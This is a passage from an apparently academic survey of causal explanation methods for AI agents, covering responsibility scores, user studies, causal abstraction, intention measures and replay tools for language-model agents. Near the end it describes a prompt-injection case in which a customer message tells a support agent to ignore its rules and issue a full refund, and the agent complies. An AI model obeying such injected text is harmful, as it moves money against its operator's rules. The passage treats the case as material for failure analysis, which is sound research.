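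But L = 1 also scores 1/8 in context 11, although the software never checked the lidar. The state-factor model links the sensor readings directly to the action, with no variables for the alarms in between. Like the abductive explanations of a classifier, these scores depend only on which action the policy gives for each input, so they cannot reveal preemption.

### Exact answers and sampling errors

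If MeanRESP checks every combination, a set of variables has a positive score exactly when it is a weak cause, meaning it satisfies the updated Halpern–Pearl definition except perhaps for minimality. A further step removes causes that contain smaller causes.

The result also depends on whether the causal model is exact. The state-factor model is exact whenever the states are discrete. The planning model is exact for tasks with a fixed maximum number of steps, because each value then depends only on values at later steps. In a task that can go on forever, two states may be reachable from each other, so each state's value depends on the other's. For such tasks, Nashed and colleagues keep only the states that the agent can reach within a chosen number of steps and remove the arrows that would create loops, which makes the model approximate. They must also round rewards and probabilities to a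 limited set of values before they can list the alternatives.

For larger problems, MeanRESP draws random samples instead of checking every combination. Sampling can miss a real cause, but it never produces a false one, because the score stays at zero until the program finds a change that meets the definition. If the true score is ρ, the probability of missing the cause after n samples is at most (1 − ρ)ⁿ. After 100 samples, this limit is about 0.6% for a cause with a score of 0.05, but 37% for one with a score of 0.01.

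Estimating the score accurately takes more samples. Nashed and colleagues prove that the estimate is off by √(ερ) or more with probability at most 2e^(−εn/3k), where ρ is the true score, n is the number of samples, k is the number of variables outside the candidate cause, and ε sets the size of the error. If the candidate cause is one of eight variables and its true score is 0.25, about 7,750 samples guarantee an error below 0.05 with 95% probability. This bound is conservative, and in their experiments the results changed little after about 2,000 samples.

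### Comparison with Shapley values

MeanRESP resembles SHAP and other methods based on the Shapley value. The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory and measures how much a player adds, on average, to the groups they could join. When it is applied to a model, the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff.

Nashed and colleagues show that sampled MeanRESP calculates an average similar to SHAP's but divides each contribution by one plus the number of witnesses. A single variable's responsibility score therefore cannot exceed its Shapley value, and changes that depend on many other changes count for less. Unlike SHAP, MeanRESP can also score several variables together.

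To see how much this matters, they explained 60 randomly chosen states in each of four environments. The policies for Taxi and Blackjack came from value iteration, and those for Lunar Lander and simulated highway driving were neural networks. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* reports these average correlations between the scores:

| Environment | Original and updated definitions | Original definition and Shapley | Updated definition and Shapley |
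|---|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Taxi | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Blackjack | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

In Lunar Lander and Taxi, the original definition of cause agreed more with Shapley values than with the updated definition. The choice between the two definitions can therefore affect an explanation more than the choice between causes and Shapley values. The lists of top-ranked variables that a user would see differed by roughly 10 to 20%. These figures measure only agreement. The experiment had no independent record of the true causes, so it could not show which method was right.

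### Two user studies

Nashed and colleagues tested their explanations on people from the United States and Canada who watched short clips of a simulated car on a highway. The car changed speed and lane according to a policy that a planner had computed in advance.

In the first study, 189 participants watched three clips. After each, they ranked seven explanations by how well they would help someone understand the car's behaviour. Four came from the new framework and cited state factors, rewards, transition probabilities or future states. The other three came from older methods that do not analyse causes, and cited state factors, rewards or transition probabilities. All seven used the same wording, "The car … because …". The participants ranked them in this order, with ties where the difference was not significant:

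1. state factors and future states, from the new framework
2. state factors, from the older method
3. rewards and transition probabilities, from the new framework
4. rewards, from the older method
5. transition probabilities, from the older method

Participants preferred the causal explanation for each kind of information that both methods covered. But they preferred the older method's explanations that cited state factors to causal explanations that cited rewards or probabilities, so the kind of information mattered as well as the method.

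Participants may also have preferred the causal explanations simply because they gave more detail. In one example, the older method's explanation for a lane change was only that the car was in the left lane. The causal explanation added that the car would hit something in that lane in 2 seconds and that the right lane was empty. A longer list of reasons from another method might have done as well.

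In the second study, 199 participants imagined being either passengers with no control over the car or drivers who could take over by pressing a key. Each participant watched eight clips, each with one explanation from the new framework, and rated on a five-point scale whether the explanation increased their trust, increased their understanding, and was necessary. Drivers and passengers gave significantly different ratings only to explanations that cited future states (p = 0.005), with weaker evidence of a difference for those that cited rewards (p = 0.06).

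The most common answer to all the questions was "somewhat agree". People who reported more understanding tended to report more trust, with a correlation of 0.68. Drivers were least likely to say they would take control after reading an explanation that cited state factors, and most likely after one that cited rewards. This could mean that reward explanations were unsettling, or that they gave drivers good reason to worry about the car. The study did not test whether taking over would have been the right decision.

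Age, gender and how often people drove made no detectable difference in either study. Nashed and colleagues acknowledge that self-reported trust is unreliable and that the simulation was not very realistic. Participants did not have to predict what the agent would do next, as they did in the StarCraft II experiments of Madumal and colleagues, so the results show which explanations people liked but not which ones helped them understand how the car made decisions.

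### Equations for a neural network

Many learning agents have no explicit rewards or values that we could read and change. The state-factor model still applies to a neural network, because we only need to run the network on altered inputs. The planning model is harder to justify. Nashed and colleagues say that it is not useful to ask how a policy network would act under different rewards, because its model of the world, if it has one, is not in a form people can interpret.

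The value equations for the training task cannot fill this gap, because a badly trained network, such as the one in the robot that turns off at every shadow, does not follow them. To apply such equations to a network, we need evidence that something inside it functions as each variable.

Causal abstraction tests whether a small causal model, such as an algorithm we think a network follows, describes how the network computes its output. We match each variable in the causal model to some of the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes an input. We then run the network on two inputs and copy the activations for one variable from the second run into the first. The causal model predicts the output when that variable takes its value from the second input. If the network's output matches the prediction for every such swap, the causal model's equations are true of the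 network.

Such a test could distinguish the two sensor-reading robots, which act identically on every street. Suppose we suspect that a network works like the robot with the alarms, and we match one group of units to the camera alarm and another to the lidar alarm. We run the network in context 11, where the camera alarm is on and the lidar alarm is off. We then replace the camera alarm's activations with those from context 00, an empty street, and hold the lidar alarm's activations fixed. Both alarms should now be off, so the network should go straight.

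If the network instead reads both sensors at once, it has no alarms, and the units we matched to the lidar alarm may carry the lidar's reading. In that case they still register the obstacle, so the network detours and the test fails. The test uses the same intervention that identified the camera as the actual cause of the first robot's detour, but applies it to the network instead of to equations we wrote.

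### Changing a plan or a goal inside an agent

Researchers have intervened in this way on game-playing agents. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent is model-free, which means its designers did not give it a model of the puzzle to plan with, so it could have learned to react to each position without looking ahead.

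They first looked for concepts that a planner would need by training probes, which are simple classifiers used to detect a concept in a network's activations. They then examined how plans formed in the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. So they also changed the plans inside the network, and found that this changed the agent's behaviour.

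Two other findings support the view that the agent plans. The internal plans appeared during training when the agent began to benefit from extra computation before acting. Their development also resembled a search that works forward from the current position and backward from the goal, extending many paths in parallel. An explanation such as "it moved left because it planned to push that box" can therefore describe part of what produced the move. This is stronger evidence of planning than being able to predict the agent by treating it as a planner, but it does not show that the network exactly follows any particular planning algorithm.

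A swap can also show that a simple explanation is incomplete. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studies an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. Some channels in the network, which are grids of activations laid out like the maze, track where the cheese is. The researchers replaced the activations in these channels with activations from mazes where the cheese was somewhere else.

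When the substituted activations came from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the agent usually steered toward the top right, where the goal had been in the past, instead of the bottom right. The intervention did affect the agent's route, but the equation "go to the location in these cheese channels" leaves out the influence of the old goal location. An explanation of the route based only on the cheese would therefore be incomplete.

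### Can any algorithm be made to fit?

The result of a causal abstraction test depends on how we map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. Without a limit on that complexity, we would learn nothing about a network from its passing the test.

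The sensor example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network reads both sensors at once and has one unit for the camera and one for the lidar. We can define its "lidar alarm" as being on when the lidar unit is on and the camera unit is off. In context 11, this alarm is off, as the equations require. If we want to turn the camera alarm off and keep the lidar alarm off, this mapping forces us to set both units to 0. That also switches off the lidar reading, which we meant to leave unchanged, so the network goes straight on and passes the test even though it contains nothing that works as an alarm.

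Most studies avoid this by using linear mappings, in which each variable corresponds to a weighted sum of activations. No weighted sum of the two units could define this lidar alarm, because it would have to be 1 for the lidar alone, 0 for the camera alone, and 0 for both together. The network therefore fails the test, as it should. But Sutter and colleagues point out that the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. Without that restriction, we have no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in exchange for a better fit.

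The mapping we choose also determines whether we count the camera's detection alone or both detections together as the cause of the detour in context 11, even though the network is the same.

One reply is that linearity is a reasonable hypothesis about how networks store information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that no large pretrained language model was then known to represent a causal variable non-linearly. But it also describes small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, whose representations are clearly non-linear, so the failure of a linear mapping does not prove that a network lacks the variable. Neuroscientists also disagree about using linear mappings to match brain activity to computational models, with some considering them too permissive and others too restrictive.

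Another reply is to restrict the interventions that can count as evidence. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, which mappings to allow is tied to which operations on the network can support a claim that it implements an algorithm, and settling this requires an account of what representations do in such explanations. This is compatible with the conclusion of Sutter and colleagues, who argue that causal abstraction needs an assumption about how networks encode information, not that it should be rejected.

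The objection is weaker against experiments that use simple mappings fixed before the test. In the maze experiment, researchers copied whole channels from one run to another, so the mapping itself could do little of the agent's computation. The agent could still fail to go to the cheese location encoded in the copied channels, and it often failed.

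## Beliefs, goals and intentions as causes of action

People usually explain an action by what the actor wanted and believed. For example, someone went to the fridge because she wanted a beer and thought there was one in it. The causal models described so far contain sensor readings, alarms, rewards and values. It is not obvious that they should also contain wants and beliefs.

Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that reasons are causes. Suppose a driver knows his passenger would like fresh air, but opens the window only because he himself is hot. He had two reasons and acted on one. Davidson thought the best account of the difference was that only one of the reasons caused the action. Georg Henrik von Wright, in *Explanation and Understanding* (1971), held that explaining an action by its purpose differs in kind from causal explanation. We can identify an ordinary cause independently of its effect,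 but we cannot establish what someone intends without relying on how she acts. For von Wright, an intention and a belief support an action much as premises support a conclusion.

These views imply different standards for explaining a trained agent's actions. If Davidson is right, "the robot detoured in order to deliver the meal" is false unless something in the robot that amounts to this goal helped cause the detour. On a view like von Wright's, the explanation succeeds if the robot's behavior makes sense in light of the goal.

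### How people explain a car's behaviour

Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, studied which explanations people give and like. Each of 54 participants watched seven of 14 short animated traffic videos, such as one in which a car turns right and stops for pedestrians. Participants described what the car did, explained why it took these actions over others to reach its goal, explained how the situation influenced it, and described changes that would have made it act differently. Half of them read that the car was self-driving, and the others read only that it was a car.

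Another 382 people rated the 986 explanations that answered the last three questions. They slightly preferred answers about goals and influences to answers about changes (estimated advantages of 0.09 and 0.10). The best predictor of a high rating was how far the raters thought an explanation referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions, regardless of which question it answered. Even among the plain descriptions, 38% contained phrases of purpose such as "in order to".

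Writers referred to goals as much when explaining the self-driving car's actions as when explaining the ordinary car's, and raters liked both sets of explanations equally well. But the rating questions always called the car self-driving, so this result shows only that writers explained the two cars alike. Readers might still judge the explanations differently if the car were described as an ordinary one.

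The low ratings for counterfactual answers also need careful interpretation, because the question asked for changes to the scene, such as removing the pedestrians, and not for a reason. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that a counterfactual can also change the action, as in "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians", which reveals a purpose. They regard explanations by purpose as implicitly causal, since the car stopped because it computed that not stopping would be worse. But their participants rated how satisfying an explanation was, and an explanation that gives an invented purpose can be as satisfying as one that gives the real purpose.

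### Root causes in the situation calculus

*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) draws on the work of the psychologist Bertram Malle, who found that about three in four explanations of intentional behaviour cite the actor's reasons. Other explanations cite what led the actor to have those reasons.

*Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (2022) adds motivation to Khan and Lespérance's logical account of knowledge and causes. Rostamigiv and Khan (2023) set out the same approach informally in *Explaining Agent Behaviour via Causal Analysis of Mental States*. Each agent has a ranked list of goals, which may conflict. Its intentions are the highest-ranked goals that are compatible with one another and with what it knows. They can therefore change when the agent learns something. They can also change when another agent makes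 a request, because agents in this model always adopt the goals that others request.

The new account keeps Khan and Lespérance's definition of a cause, but the effect can now be an intention. An action *a* explains an outcome if either of these holds:

- *a* is a cause of the outcome.
- Some other action already explains the outcome, its agent performed it with a certain intention, and *a* caused that intention.

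In their example, a rescue drone has to reach a destination by way of one of two points, which we can call A and B. Its most important goal is to get there, and a less important one is to visit A on the way. The drone does not know that there is a thunderstorm at A, but its controller does. Leaving out some messages to a second drone, this is what happens:

1. The drone takes off.
2. The controller tells it about the storm.
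3. The controller asks it to visit B.
4. The drone flies to B.
5. The drone flies on to the destination.

The drone's flight to B is the direct cause of its visit, and taking off is an indirect cause because the drone had to be in the air. If the drone flew there because it intended to visit B, we can also ask what caused that intention. Rostamigiv and Khan identify the controller's request as the cause, so the request also explains the visit. If the controller had some intention in making the request, we could ask what caused that intention too, but in this example the controller starts with no goals of its own.

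This explanation omits the storm warning, which someone who asks why the drone chose B rather than A would surely want to hear about. With A closed, the drone would have had to go through B even without the request. The definition has no place for a foil (here, A), so we have to ask about A separately. The warning caused the drone to stop intending to visit A at step 2, when it learned that it could not fly there.

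An explanation can also include too much. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) describes a power plant whose cooling system fails, is repaired, and then fails again. The repair counts as an indirect cause of the second failure, because a system has to be working before it can fail. The first failure is also a cause, because a working system cannot be repaired. Someone has to select from such a list of causes before it is useful.

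Like *Knowing Why*, Rostamigiv and Khan's account assumes that actions are predictable. It also assumes that we know the order of the actions and the intention behind each one, and the assumption about intentions is harder to meet for a learning agent. Rostamigiv and Khan leave identifying intentions to a separate goal-recognition module, but do not specify how it works. Khan and colleagues extend the definition of a cause to continuous change, such as a reactor core heating up.

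### Intentions estimated from behaviour

Intention-aware policy graphs, which Montese used for the braking car, are one way to fill this gap. They require only a record of what the agent did and what happened next. An analyst first chooses a simplified description of the states, such as what the agent is holding and whether the soup is ready. The program then counts how often each combination of action and next state followed each state, which gives the probabilities P(s′, a | s).

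The analyst also proposes desires. A desire d consists of a set of states and an action to carry out in one of them, such as handing over soup at the counter. The intention to fulfil d from state s is the probability that the agent will reach one of these states and carry out the action:

I_d(s) = Σ P(path) × P(desired action | last state of the path)

The sum covers every path from s to a desired state on which the agent has not already fulfilled d. If the agent is holding a dish next to a finished pot and I_d(s) for delivering soup is 0.82, it will probably deliver soup. The program can also describe the most likely path, which is to fill the dish, move right, move down and hand over the soup. To explain a single action, the program calculates how much that action is expected to raise I_d.

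Because a low value is a poor basis for an explanation, the analyst sets a commitment threshold and ignores intentions below it. A higher threshold makes the remaining explanations more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested this on Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver onion soup, using 1,500 recorded games for each graph. With a threshold of 0.5, they could identify an intention for one agent 77% of the time, and its average probability of fulfilling that intention was 91%. In a different kitchen, they could identify an intention for the agents that specialised in delivering soup only about 15% of the time, because those agents spent most of the game apparently idle.

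Unlike an action influence model, the method does not assume that the agent is competent. In a third kitchen, one agent never reached a state from which it could fulfil any of the proposed desires. Its team still scored about 102 points a game, because its partner did all the work. The graphs can also help locate faults. In one game, an agent had no recognisable intention for about 80 steps, and its partner turned out to have failed to pass it a plate.

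But I_d is calculated from the agent's action probabilities, so it cannot be a separate cause of the same actions. Here, "It filled the dish because it intended to deliver soup" means that an agent behaving this way usually goes on to deliver soup. This may satisfy von Wright, but Davidson would still want to know what produced the behaviour. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also note that the graphs cannot properly explain why an agent did not do something else, especially if it never tried the alternative.

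### Trying and succeeding

*Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour* (Gimenez-Abalos, 2024) moves from explaining single actions to explaining intentions, and then to explaining the deliberation behind them. At the last stage, one might ask why the agent prioritised delivering soup over adding an onion to the pot. Answering this requires knowing how strongly the agent favours each goal, which I_d does not measure.

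Montese explains that the measure mixes the agent's choices with the difficulty of the task. Imagine one agent that tries to deliver soup with probability 0.8 but drops it half the time because the floor is slippery. Another tries with probability 0.4 and always succeeds. Both have an intention of 0.4. Montese's remedy, still in development, is to calculate the potential intention as well. This is the highest value I_d could reach if the agent chose every action so as to fulfil the desire:

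| Floor | Probability of trying | Probability of success after trying | Intention | Potential intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slippery | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| dry | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |

The agent on the slippery floor achieves 80% of what is possible there, and the one on the dry floor only 40%. So the first is more committed to delivering soup, although both deliver it equally often.

A low share could still mean that the agent on the dry floor prefers to do something else, or that it never learned that walking to the counter gets soup delivered. Although potential intention separates what the agent does from what the world allows, it does not show whether the agent's behaviour is due to what it wants or what it believes.

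### Many goals, one pattern of behaviour

An agent's behaviour alone is not enough to identify its preferences. If every outcome has a reward of zero, every policy is optimal, so any behaviour is consistent with having no preferences. Uncertainty about the agent's beliefs adds more possible explanations. If a robot turns away from every shadow, we cannot tell from watching it whether it is trying to deliver meals and mistakes shadows for obstacles, or recognises shadows and has learned to avoid them.

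We can rule out some of these goals by changing the situation, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) bases a definition of intention on this idea. Under this definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good with that outcome guaranteed. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still want the fire, so destroying the car was a side effect.

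For the planning robot in the previous section, when there was no penalty for getting stuck, a detour was worth 8 and going straight on was worth 7.2. If going straight on were also guaranteed to end in a delivery, it would be worth 9, which is at least 8, so the robot detours with the intention of delivering the meal. If the detour also wakes a dog, the robot does not intend to wake it, because even if the dog were guaranteed to wake either way, going straight on would still be worth 7.2, less than the detour's 8.

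The full definition compares whole policies, allows several outcomes to be intended together, and guarantees them only in the circumstances where this is needed. The robot would have got past the obstacle anyway in 80% of cases, so no guarantee is needed in those cases. This has the odd consequence that the robot intentionally causes the delivery only when the obstacle would have stopped it, even though it cannot tell the two cases apart. People do not ordinarily make this distinction. Ward and colleagues accept this kind of result because they want an agent to count as intentionally causing only what depends on its choice. They also prove that whenever an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

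Ward and colleagues' definition revises one that Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner published in 2018. In the earlier version, an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it means to influence the relevant variable and the outcome is the best possible under its policy. Ward and colleagues object with the example of a video recommender that scores highest when a user falls asleep with the app running, although it cannot influence whether the user falls asleep. On the earlier definition, the recommender intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep.

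To apply either definition, we need to know the agent's beliefs and preferences. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural test, in which we guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the test gives the same answers as their main definition if the agent would choose the best policy after any change to its environment, and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

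They apply the test to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a game in which the player runs right and collects a coin. One agent was trained only on levels with the coin at the far right, where getting the coin and reaching the end require the same actions. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for running there. Another agent, trained with coins in varied places, stopped heading for the end once it could get the coin at the start, so it passes the test.

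It is harder to change only the outcome with language models. GPT-4 told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin, which suggests that getting help to him was a reason for the first answer. But the same test gives a misleading result in another case. GPT-4 translated some instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The test would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, but more likely the added sentence revealed what the text was about.

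We can therefore reasonably ascribe a goal to a trained system when the goal predicts what the system does after changes for which rival goals would predict different behavior. The range of changes tested limits how well supported the ascription is. To make a causal claim like Davidson's, we would also need to measure the belief or preference separately from the action and show that changing it changes the action.

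### When a language model's action does not match its beliefs

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attempted such measurements on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model had to pick up a key, open a locked door and reach a goal on a small grid. At every step it received the whole grid as text, wrote out its reasoning and chose one of four moves. The researchers recorded 3,194 decisions and could calculate the best moves for each.

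To estimate the model's beliefs, they trained probes on its activations to predict its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open, and in separate runs they asked it questions about the grid. To estimate its preferences, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers values from choices. They looked for a value for each state such that the model tended to move to the neighbouring state with the highest value.

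From these estimates they calculated the belief–action gap, which is the expected value of the best single move, given the decoded beliefs, minus the expected value of the move the model made. They separately calculated how much certainty about the state would add to the expected value of the best move. Suppose the probes give two positions equal probability. Moving left is worth 1 in the first position and 0 in the second, moving right is worth 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and moving up is worth 0.6 in both. Up is the best single move, so a model that goes left has a gap of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Certainty about the position would raise the expected value of the best move from 0.6 to 1, a further gain of 0.4.

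Okcu and colleagues compared moves that they forced the model to make before any reasoning with those it made afterwards. The right-hand columns cover only states that the probes had not seen in training:

| Average | All decisions, before | All decisions, after | New states, before | New states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of certainty | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

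After reasoning, the model's moves fitted its decoded beliefs and preferences better, but the beliefs were less precise, so the improvement did not come from greater precision. In new states, the probes found the exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards.

The weak point is the preference estimates, which predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves in new states before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards. Guessing among four moves would give 25%. Part of the measured gap may therefore come from errors in these estimates. Okcu and colleagues also fitted preferences separately for before and after reasoning, so the two gaps are not on exactly the same scale.

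The clearest mismatches do not depend on these estimates. In three cases, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked, that the way was blocked. It gave these answers in separate runs, so it may not have used this information when choosing its move. If so, the belief was available but was not a reason for the move, much like the passenger's wish for fresh air.

To see how decisions formed, Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move. It typically settled on its final choice about halfway through. Before that, it changed its preferred move six times on average, and these changes rarely followed from a corrected belief. For 682 of the changes, the researchers had also asked the model about the nearby walls, the key and the door, and an answer switched between right and wrong in only 14. In 66 of the 161 changes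 from a best move to a worse one, all the answers stayed correct.

They then intervened on the written reasoning and on the activations:

- They gave the model the grid from one decision and part of the reasoning from another. It assigned a probability of about 0.6 to 0.67 to the move that belonged with the reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the one that belonged with the grid.
- They added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched if it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and switched 62.5% of the time if the probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases.
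- They edited activations near the end of the reasoning, at a place from which they could read how decided the model was. Pushing the activations toward a particular move produced it 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random push of the same size. Replacing the activations of the last 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases at best.

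The written reasoning clearly influenced the move. But transplanted reasoning includes a description of another grid, a different plan and often a named move, so we cannot tell whether the model acted on a belief, a preference or a plain instruction. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that the failed edits do not show that the model ignores the information in those activations, since other edits might have worked. They chose where to edit because the activations there showed how decided the model was, not because those activations represented a belief about the grid. To find out whether a belief such as "the door is locked" caused a move, one would have to change the model's representation of the door, leave the grid and the written reasoning unchanged, and see whether the model moved differently.

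## Interventions on a running agent

People who use an agent can intervene on it by changing what it sees, replacing one of its actions or altering a tool's reply, and then letting it continue. These interventions require no knowledge of the agent's network. Most users cannot intervene on the network itself by editing its activations.

### Why watching an agent is not enough

In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) argue that a record of what an agent did is not enough to determine what drives the agent. They demonstrate this with trained agents in six small grid worlds.

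In one of these worlds, the agent walks up a wide corridor to a T-junction, with a reward at either the left or the right end. A grass tile at the start of the corridor means the reward is on the left, and a sand tile means it is on the right. The agent sees only the squares next to it, so the tile is out of sight by the time it has to turn. Déletang and colleagues gave internal memory to one agent but not to another, yet both nearly always reached the reward.

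They suspected that an agent could store the information in its position, by walking along the left wall after seeing grass and along the right wall after seeing sand. So in some runs they waited until the agent was close to the junction and pushed it to the opposite wall. The table gives the estimated probability that the agent reached the correct end:

| Tile and intervention | Agent with memory | Agent without memory |
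|---|---|---|
| grass, no push | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| sand, no push | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| grass, pushed to the right wall | 99.6% | 10.7% |
| sand, pushed to the left wall | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The grass tile was a but-for cause of both agents' left turns, since each would have turned right after seeing sand. But the agent without memory turned left because it was standing by the left wall. The tile and the wall almost always match in undisturbed runs, so we couldn't learn from any number of those runs which one an agent relies on at the junction. The push changes which wall the agent is standing by without changing the tile.

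In another of the six worlds, two agents step left or right at the same moment. One leads and the other copies it, apart from occasional random steps. The record looks the same whichever agent leads, but if we force one to step left, the other's response is evidence of who copies whom.

Such experiments test a hypothesis somebody already has. If Déletang and colleagues had not thought of the wall, they would have had no reason to push the agent. They also had a simulator that fixed the random seed, the number from which a program generates all its random choices, so they could rewind a run, change one thing and replay the rest exactly.

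### A language-model agent's run as a causal model

An agent built on a language model works by producing text, some of which calls tools. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, writes a run of such an agent as a causal model with four kinds of variable:

- The state at step k is the exact text the model decides from, including its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and all the messages so far.
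- The action at step k is what the model writes next. The model samples it from a probability distribution that depends on the state.
- The observation at step k is the result that a tool returns.
- The outcome is a score between 0 and 1, which a function supplied by the developer calculates from the whole run.

Each state contains all the earlier actions and observations, so any step can affect every later one.

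In Shah's main example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give a refund, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The tool call moves the money, but the agent has already decided by then. Language models that only read the log of a failed run are poor at finding the responsible step. Shah reports that the best were right about 14% of the time on the Who&When benchmark.

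Causal Agent Replay, Shah's open-source program, offers five interventions on a step:

- draw the action again from the same model in the same state
- force a particular action
- replace the tool's result
- edit the message history
- switch to another model from that step onward

The program then lets the agent make a new decision at every later step. Because the model samples its actions, continuations can differ, so the program generates many and compares the distribution of their outcomes with the outcome of the original run.

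To find the responsible step, the program redraws steps, which changes only the random draw. If the refund often disappears when the agent makes its decision again, the decision mattered. But redrawing the order lookup, an earlier and harmless step, also makes the refund disappear, because the agent then has to repeat its decision. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero and calls it the point of commitment. In the refund example this is the decision, since redrawing the later tool call or confirmation doesn't prevent the refund.

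This identifies where the agent decided on the refund, but not which facts led to that decision. To find those facts, we need to edit the history, for example by deleting the hidden instruction, and check whether the agent still decides on a refund.

### Steps that matter together

Examining one step at a time works badly when steps interact. Suppose a run fails only if two independent steps both go wrong. Both went wrong in the actual run, and each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so it lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.3² = 0.09. Redrawing only the second lowers it from 1 to 0.3. The two effects, 0.91 and 0.7, add up to 1.61, well over the 0.91 to be explained.

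Shah also calculates Shapley values, which divide the total increase in the probability of failure among the steps. A step's Shapley value is the average increase when we hold that step at its actual action, taken over the different choices of which other steps to hold as well. Holding the first step raises the probability from 0.09 to 0.3 if the second is free, and from 0.3 to 1 if the second is held. These increases are 0.21 and 0.7, so the first step's Shapley value is their average, 0.455. The second step has the same value.

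We can do the same calculation for redundant steps, where either mistake would have been enough:

| The run fails if | Effect of redrawing the first step | Effect of redrawing the second | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| both steps go wrong | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.455 |
| either step goes wrong | 0.49 | 0 | 0.245 |

In the redundant case, redrawing the second step never helps, because the first mistake is still there. The point-of-commitment rule therefore identifies only the first step, even though the two mistakes were equally serious and have equal Shapley values.

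Shah tested the program on artificial models with known answers. In a three-step model, it correctly identified the decisive step. In a model that failed only if two steps both went wrong, the program gave those steps Shapley values of 0.44 and 0.45 and gave an irrelevant third step a value near 0. The values summed to 0.909, close to the exact total of 0.91. These tests show that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. The demonstrations with language models used imitation tools, because re-running a real refund tool would send real money.

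### Explaining the failure or explaining the action

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) analyzes only failed runs. For each step except the last, a language model proposes three small corrections. The program applies each correction and works out how the rest of the run would have gone. A step is causally responsible if at least one correction turns the failure into a success. Among the corrections that work, the program keeps the one that changes the fewest words.

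| Benchmark | Task | Failed runs | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 330 | 173 (52.4%) |
| MBPP | programming | 488 | 201 (41.2%) |
| SealQA Hard | questions that need web searches | 146 | 32 (21.9%) |
| MedBrowseComp | medical questions that need browsing | 335 | 149 (44.5%) |

In total, the corrections repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%. On the programming tasks, the program could run the corrected code. On the two browsing benchmarks, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would have succeeded. Bonagiri and colleagues checked samples of these repairs by hand and found that about one in ten, or slightly more, was wrong on each benchmark. The model that proposed corrections also had access to the right answer, though it was instructed not to use the answer directly. Without the answer, the repair rate fell by 21 percentage points on SealQA Hard,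 nearly all of the reported rate, and by 6 points on MedBrowseComp. It did not fall on the other two benchmarks.

A successful correction shows that a better step would have rescued the run, but not that the original step was a mistake. A sensible web search would count as responsible for the failure if a search the agent would never have thought of would have led straight to the answer. Halpern and Pass's example of the bomb with a 100-digit code raises the same problem. Redrawing the step avoids this problem because the alternatives are steps the agent might actually have taken. But redrawing can't reveal a mistake the agent makes every time, while a correction can.

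Some actions need explaining even though nothing failed. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is asked about a late parcel and immediately issues a refund. The customer may be delighted, so a method that looks for failures would find none. The agent's memory contained records of earlier refunds that had earned high ratings.

Their method, agentic attribution, explains an action regardless of its outcome. It divides the history into components, such as a user's message, a retrieved memory or a tool's result, and reveals them to the model one at a time. After each one, it calculates how probable the model now finds the action that the agent eventually took. The score of component i is

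gᵢ = log p(action | components 1 to i) − log p(action | components 1 to i − 1)

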